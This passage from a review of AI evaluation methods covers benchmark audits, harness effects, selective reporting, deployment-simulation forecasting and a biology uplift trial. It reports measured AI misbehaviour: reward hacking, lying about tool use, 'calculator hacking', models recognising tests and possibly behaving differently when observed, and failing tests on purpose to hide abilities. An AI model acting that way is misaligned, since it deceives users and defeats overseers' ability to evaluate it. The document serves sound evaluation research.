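$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mf}/5 + \sigma^2_e/25}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models that holds across formats, $\sigma^2_{mf}$ is the variance between models that changes with the format, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variation between repeats. For human oversight the three values are 0.154, 0.047 and 0.223, which gives 0.894. No other outcome reached 0.80, the usual standard for decisions about an individual case. Accepting criticism came next at 0.77, shutdown was at 0.31, and four outcomes were at zero. The models did differ on one of those four, the deletion of a model's parameters, but the pattern of differences changed completely from one format to another.

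The overall results did not show this range. Across all 15 outcomes, 87.6% of the variation specific to a model depended on the format, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data with no format effect. Someone who saw only that figure would discard the answers about human oversight along with the rest. It would also be a mistake to trust the answers about deletion after checking only those about human oversight.

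The study is a preprint from a short research sprint, and its main analysis covers only five models because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too few usable answers. Five models allow only a rough estimate of how much models differ, and the highest of the 15 coefficients is probably partly due to chance. The study also measures stated preferences, not conduct. Still, a test for deception also depends on a particular scenario and wording, so developers should check it in the same way.

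Hung's figures suggest that testers would gain more from adding formats than from adding repeats. Doubling the number of repeats would raise the overall coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. The new formats have to be substantially different, though, because asking models to choose and asking them to predict their own choice gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99).

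Agreement between tests can also rule out noise, because unrelated errors don't produce a consistent ranking. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and finds that many safety benchmarks that don't follow ability also have very low correlations with one another. The three jailbreak tests are the exception, probably in part because they share a set of harmful requests.

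Wang and colleagues have better evidence, from two tests with different designs. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the other test gives a model forbidden questions inside jailbreak prompts. After adjustment for ability, results on the two tests correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but willingness to help with harmful requests seems to be a consistent property of a model that an ability score mostly doesn't capture.

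Benchmarks that share other safety labels agree less with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. Some may be noisy, or they may measure different things under the same label. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks in the same group did.

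Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer that relies on BBQ to measure bias is therefore largely testing reasoning again. According to the same study, BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models.

### Models from different developers

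Models with similar general ability can get very different safety results, as Wang and colleagues' data show. Amazon's Nova Lite and Mistral Large scored 42% and 44% on GPQA, but on AgentHarm, Nova Lite scored 0.76 for safety and Mistral Large scored 0.24, though AgentHarm counts a model as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails. GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.3 70B both scored about 50% on GPQA, but GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.94 and Llama 0.31 for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. These are among the widest contrasts in the data, but nobody could have predicted them from the GPQA scores.

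The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, compares newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has only 25 scenarios, so the gap between Astra and the Claude models could easily be chance, but the gap between those three models and the other two is far too large to be.

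In the tracker's prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Nvidia's model did badly even though Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* concludes that a model's performance depends heavily on the type of test. That may be true, but the figures it cites for the two tests are for different models, and Anthropic's models did well on both.

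Neither report gives ability scores for these models, so weaker ability could explain part of the differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models of similar ability, with capability scores from 0.86 to 0.92, and finds that their resistance to repeated attacks ranges from 0.15 to 0.52. But 13 of the 70 values in its table are estimates, and a difference in capability scores may not be equivalent to a difference of the same size in resistance scores.

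*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a test in which the cost of defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

Safety results don't reliably improve as models get better over time, either. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports minimal year-on-year improvement in how often models refuse harmful chemistry questions. A new version can even be worse in some ways. GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports more often than an earlier version did, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

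### Which safety tests add to an ability score

The case that safety tests add information beyond general ability is strongest for tests of whether a model helps with harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak. A release team that already has an ability score should run at least two such tests with different designs.

Tests of reward hacking, prompt injection, honesty and blackmail probably add information too, because models differ so much on them. But there is little evidence that a different set of scenarios would rank the models in the same order. Until a developer has that evidence, it should treat these tests as diagnostics.

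ETHICS, TruthfulQA and BBQ accuracy are labelled as safety measures, but they have provided little information beyond general ability scores. A team short of time would lose less information by dropping these than by dropping a second jailbreak test.

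## Audits of benchmarks, indexes and published results

All these comparisons assume that the published scores are roughly right. Auditors have checked the questions, software and reporting behind some of the best-known scores and found faults in single benchmarks, an index and large sets of tests.

### Flawed and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024, became a standard test of coding ability. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Those tests come from the programmers who fixed the original bug.

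OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

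The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, although The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and flaws in the test may explain that slowdown better than limits in the models.

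The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test questions or answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A benchmark's total score doesn't show how much overly strict tests have lowered it or leaked answers have raised it.

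OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents examined these in more depth, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

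Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them, even if it solved every sound task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

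Questions written by experts can be just as faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The revision raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. The old version was therefore good enough to rank models, but it understated what they could do. Errors of the same kind in a test for a dangerous ability would make models look safer than they are.

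Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can find such faults only if benchmark results are available question by question. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. A rising average does not show whether models have improved or have seen the questions. Publishing the questions would make leaks more likely, but a developer can check its own results question by question without doing so.

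A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should first check the tasks the model failed, because a broken task can hide the ability. To claim that the model is useful, it should first check the tasks the model passed, since some tests may have accepted wrong solutions. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model often failed, so it would have missed most tests with this second flaw.

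### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software, tools and settings through which a model takes a test. It can change a score more than the choice of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and a model scores well if it solves them in about as few moves as people need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

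The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in a more expensive run with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

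OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's own products use the changed settings, and the company recommends them to anyone comparing models.

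ARC Prize argues that only the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between developers, and it now publishes both results with labels. This seems right, because the two scores measure different things. A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's products should care more about the score from the other harness. A developer testing for a dangerous ability should use the strongest harness that a capable user could build, which may be neither of these. If the developer's policy set a danger threshold of 80% on such a test, the choice of harness alone would decide whether Astra crossed it.

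Comparing scores from different harnesses is a serious mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

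Chatbot Arena's blind comparisons have no fixed questions to leak, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few developers test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The study used data on two million comparisons.

Publishing only the best score from several privately tested variants inflates the result. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Scoring the chosen variant on new votes would remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues propose that the leaderboard permanently publish every private result and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

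"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers got far more data from Chatbot Arena than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high rank may therefore partly reflect training on the kind of prompts that Arena users write.

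Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely users saw them. They disclose this interest. The private testing they describe misleads outsiders more than the developer, which knows how many variants it tried. But the winning score could still mislead a release team that received no other scores.

### What suspect benchmarks do to an index

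An index spreads its weight over many benchmarks, which should limit the damage from any one of them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested this while studying how fast AI becomes cheaper at a fixed level of ability. To measure ability, Zhu fitted a scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models, using a method much like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, link the older models to the newer ones.

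Zhu checked whether each anchor works the same way for models from different years. If recent models do better on a benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and older models don't, the recent ones may have trained on its questions. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way showed differences between years. These differences don't prove contamination, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

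Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models, but the estimated yearly fall in prices changed much more. The table shows this estimate under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's ability, with Zhu's logarithmic rates converted to percentages.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the suspect six |
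|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (the planned method) | 40% | 29% |
| Regression calibration | 53% | 30% |
| Point estimates, as if exact | 59% | 32% |

The prices are identical in both columns, so the difference comes from the distances between models on the scale. For example, three models could have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 in one fit and 1, 2 and 5 in another, which keeps their order but triples the gap between the second and third. The evidence for such a change isn't conclusive here, because the difference between the columns could be due to chance under the planned method, although it is clearer under the other two.

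The Code of Practice's comparison with a reference model requires only the order of the models' index scores. A release rule triggered by a gain of more than five points on the index depends on the size of the difference between scores, and a few suspect benchmarks could determine whether the rule applies.

Even the order of close rivals is less certain than a correlation of 0.998 implies, because across 496 models a typical model could still move about nine places. The strongest models would probably move less, because they have results on more benchmarks and Zhu could estimate their ability more precisely. But precision doesn't remove a bias that all the results share, and developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors. A team that relies on an index can refit it without the benchmarks it distrusts and see whether its decision changes.

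### Batteries of weak tests

A battery of evaluations keeps results separate, so a fault in one test can't distort the others. But each result then needs its own supporting evidence, and most published benchmarks offer little. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

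Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design captures what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The definition of "harmlessness" is a typical example.

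Ten typical benchmarks from this collection would thus include about five with some evidence of validity and one or two with error estimates. These shares are rough, because the review covers academic work up to 2024 and two experts coding the same article agreed only moderately. They also don't cover the private tests that developers run for dangerous abilities.

Bean and colleagues' checklist is for benchmark designers, but a release team can apply much of it to existing tests. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed format, so a model can fail because of a misplaced bracket. The team can test formatting separately or allow retries. It can also calculate its own error margins, which takes minutes if it has the results for each question.

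*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum. A team with 20 such tests may have only about ten that can distinguish its new model from the last one. A near-maximum score on an ability test shows only that the model is at least that good, so it can't rule out a dangerous level of ability beyond the test's range.

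Saturation is less of a problem for a safety floor. If every recent model stays within its instructions on a test, the test can't rank them, but it can still show that the next model is worse, provided it is hard enough that a worse model would fail. Jiang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output that could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023. Safety researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

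### Selective and incomparable reporting

Outsiders see only what a developer publishes, and the developer can change it within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launch page archived on 3 and 4 September.

| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
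| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Other revisions favoured rivals. Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the figures reflected its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted developers to report what had changed and why. Since OpenAI reversed several revisions and some helped its competitors, hurried correction explains them at least as well as deliberate inflation.

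Readers still can't tell how meaningful the drop in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% is. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, doesn't give the number of questions in this internal hallucination test. If the two figures came from separate runs of 100 questions each, the gap would be less than one standard error. With 5,000 questions each, it would be more than six standard errors. Noise of "a few percentage points" would matter little for a score of 83%, but it would be as large as the hallucination rate.

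OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also states that each score is the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. It gives the model 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%. The two figures match ARC Prize's results at two different effort settings. That difference is trivial, but with the Standard harness the same model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, so a maximum can be a poor guide to performance at the setting most customers use.

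Publishing more results doesn't necessarily make models easier to compare. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense each of 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in all, onto something like a trading card. Developers had often run different tests, and when they had run the same one, they often used different versions, tools or settings. This is a serious problem for customers, regulators and any developer that wants to claim its model is no riskier than a competitor's, though less so for a developer comparing its new model with its own previous one.

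Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found the same gaps on a much larger scale in *EVALUATION CARDS*. Reuel, the lead author, is the same Reuel whom Forlini quoted. The team collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of those settings and the developers supplied none.

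Independent checks are rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' figures for the same measure in 181 cases, and in 52% of these the figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold ignores the size of the test, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing the settings used.

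### When more tests help

More tests reduce errors that are independent of one another. Suppose each test's score is off by an error of its own, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, plus an error that all the tests share, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The error in the average of $n$ tests then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{n}}$$

If, to use invented values, each test has an error of 6 points of its own and all tests share an error of 4 points, a single test is typically off by 7.2 points, the average of ten by 4.4 and the average of 100 by 4.0. Neither averaging the results nor reading them separately removes the shared error, because it affects every result.

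Adding a second test helps when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, as with a wrong answer key in a mathematics test and a badly worded task in a test of office work. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro share a flaw, because both take their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix. Auditors found overly strict tests in both. A developer that ran both would have seen two low scores for the same reason and might have treated them as confirmation of each other. Leaked questions are also a shared error, because they mostly raise the scores of newer models.

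Different tests can also share a source of error if the same people own, run or grade them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a set of 50. That doesn't show that OpenAI misused them, and the 50 held-out questions allow a check for misuse. But if one company commissions the questions, chooses the settings and decides which results to publish, adding ten more tests under the same arrangement does little to reassure outsiders. Tests by an outside evaluator with its own questions and harness would reassure them more.

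A team may also make better use of its time by checking its existing tests than by adding new ones, and checking is getting easier. In OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit, "sound" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any task that the AI reviewers had flagged. If a team has a week before launch and ten agent tests that all run in the same harness, it will probably learn more from repeating two of them in a different harness and reading the failed attempts than from adding an eleventh.

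## Tests of prediction: do pre-release results forecast what follows?

An audit can show that a benchmark's answer key is correct, but even a flawless test may be a poor guide to what a model does after release. Evaluators can test this directly by recording what the pre-release results imply and comparing that with what happens once people use the model. This comparison is the strongest kind of evidence about a test because the outcome lies outside the test, where leaked questions can't improve it.

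Few studies compare pre-release results with what follows. The largest examines misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Others measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work or programming, or test whether the ranking of competing agents holds on new tasks.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They all work for OpenAI, which owns the models and the data.

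The forecast starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying details. Each conversation is cut off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content or conduct, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouraging unhealthy dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is its forecast rate. After release, GPT-5 Thinking grades real conversations with the new model to measure the same 20 rates.

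Suppose a user's third message to GPT-5.2 asked for the price of a train ticket. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 would see the conversation up to that message and write its own answer. If it made up a price and claimed to have found it online, the grader would count one case of lying about tools.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, programmers who use the models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI learn from their data.

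Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the 20 categories. The second was to assume that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first version on 6 March 2026, improved its software after the model came out, and fixed the final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation.

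### Large changes and small ones

For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54% of the time, in the categories that both covered. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The first two percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the hard prompts seven. Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremism, where the hard prompts gave a rate of 0% for every model and so predicted no change. The 13 cases include only large changes, and a release team can't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the hard prompts 16.

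The hard prompts gave a separate result for each category, but these results often moved together like a single score. For GPT-5.1, they predicted a rise in all eight categories where they showed any change, but four of those rates fell in real use. For GPT-5.2, they predicted a fall in all eight, and three rates rose in real use. The simulation also wrongly predicted a fall in every category for GPT-5.2, but for GPT-5.1 it correctly predicted two of the four falls that the hard prompts missed.

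Results on hard prompts also poorly predict how common a misbehaviour will be in real use. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 7.7% of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 to none of them. In real use, the rate of such replies fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies. The last row adds up all 20 categories, and may count a reply more than once.

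| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sum of all 20 | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

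The simulation clearly predicted that lies about tools would triple. However, it also predicted that false statements of fact would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

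Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and ChatGPT. To show this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations in the simulated environment, and several rates still came out wrong. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two environments had matched, and say they have since fixed the main mismatch. Testing whether that is enough will require forecasts for later models.

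Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual number of incidents. The simulation beat the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The worse average doesn't prove that the simulation adds nothing, because three categories dominate it. The simulation's large gain on lies about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on false statements of fact, so the overall result depended on calculator hacking.

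The simulation also predicted rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not be treated as confirmatory, because they made one of the corrections to the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so an old model's rates also correlate closely with a new model's. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates used unchanged as the forecast.

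The last row of the table bears on whether separate results are better than their total. A team that added up the 20 forecasts would have expected misbehaviour to rise by 1% and might have seen no reason for concern. One of the separate forecasts correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but another was falsely reassuring about calculator hacking, so the team would have needed some way to tell which forecasts to trust.

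A sample of real conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that the search would have found this behaviour before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew was there.

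### Tests that models can recognise

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests, some public and some private, covered mathematics, programming, scheming and reward hacking. The copy's reasoning mostly referred to obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

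A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one while it is working. Two other measures come closer to detecting whether it does, because they look at the model's reasoning. In tests of scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly stated that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

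These figures are so similar across different kinds of test that recognition is a likely source of the shared error that adding tests to a battery can't remove. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognised tests as reliably as the detector did, it would misbehave in at most about 0.01% of the battery's conversations and about 0.95% of conversations with real users. That is a worst case, since the study didn't measure how much recognising tests changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

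Models' ability to recognise tests is mainly a problem for propensity evaluations. A model that recognises a mathematics exam usually has no reason to underperform, although a model might fail a test on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. Williams and colleagues found no ability tests in which GPT-5.2 wrote that its alignment was being tested.

### A representative sample against hard prompts

The study behind the 92% and 54% figures compares a random sample of what people ask with a selection of prompts that had caused trouble before. The random sample predicted everyday rates better. Both methods gave separate results for each category, and neither produced an aggregate index of ability, so the figures don't show that many evaluations are better than one benchmark. They support adding realistic material to a set of evaluations more than making the set longer.

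Hard prompts test what a model does in rare and dangerous situations, which almost never appear in a random sample. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million. Even the check on 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping traditional tests for rare, severe risks.

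The outcome is also not fully independent of the test, because the same automatic graders produce both the forecast and the later measurement. If a grader misses a subtle kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate. The graders of dishonesty also rely on reading the model's reasoning, so they would miss a model that learned to conceal its intentions there. The study counts bad replies rather than the harm they caused.

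The conversations come from users of the previous model, so they will contain few requests for things that only the new model can do. The limitation is serious for agents, because the simulation also has to imitate the files and services they work with. Williams and colleagues tested one solution on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. Another model simulated the tools, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool results. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids. The simulations were about as convincing as the real sessions, but that doesn't show that they predict misbehaviour equally well.

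Outsiders can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were still right about which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time. An outside evaluator could use such forecasts as a rough check on a developer's figures.

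### Novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial can measure what people achieve with a model's help, which neither benchmarks nor simulated conversations capture. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers in such a trial randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare their results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human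 cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a laboratory virus. Participants had no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on three biology benchmarks, which covered laboratory protocols, virology and DNA assembly. Leading models had already outperformed experts on similar tests. Yet only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

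Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The 27% prediction was clearly far too high. The trial provides much weaker evidence about how much AI helped, because so few people in either group succeeded. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted ratio of 2.25. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

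There are signs that AI helped modestly. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, versus 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

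Several things could explain the gap between the benchmarks and the trial. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, so more experienced users might have got more help.

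All three benchmarks had a model answer written questions by itself, so they weren't independent reasons to expect success. None would have shown that a novice couldn't turn the model's answers into laboratory work. To find out how much a model helps novices, a release team needs to include them in at least one test.

Participants in the trial could switch freely between many models, so Hong and colleagues couldn't check whether models with higher scores on biology benchmarks gave more help. The trial therefore doesn't show that these benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Researchers would need to assign people to different models to find out. The results apply to models from mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because both models and users have been improving.

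### Programmers with and without AI

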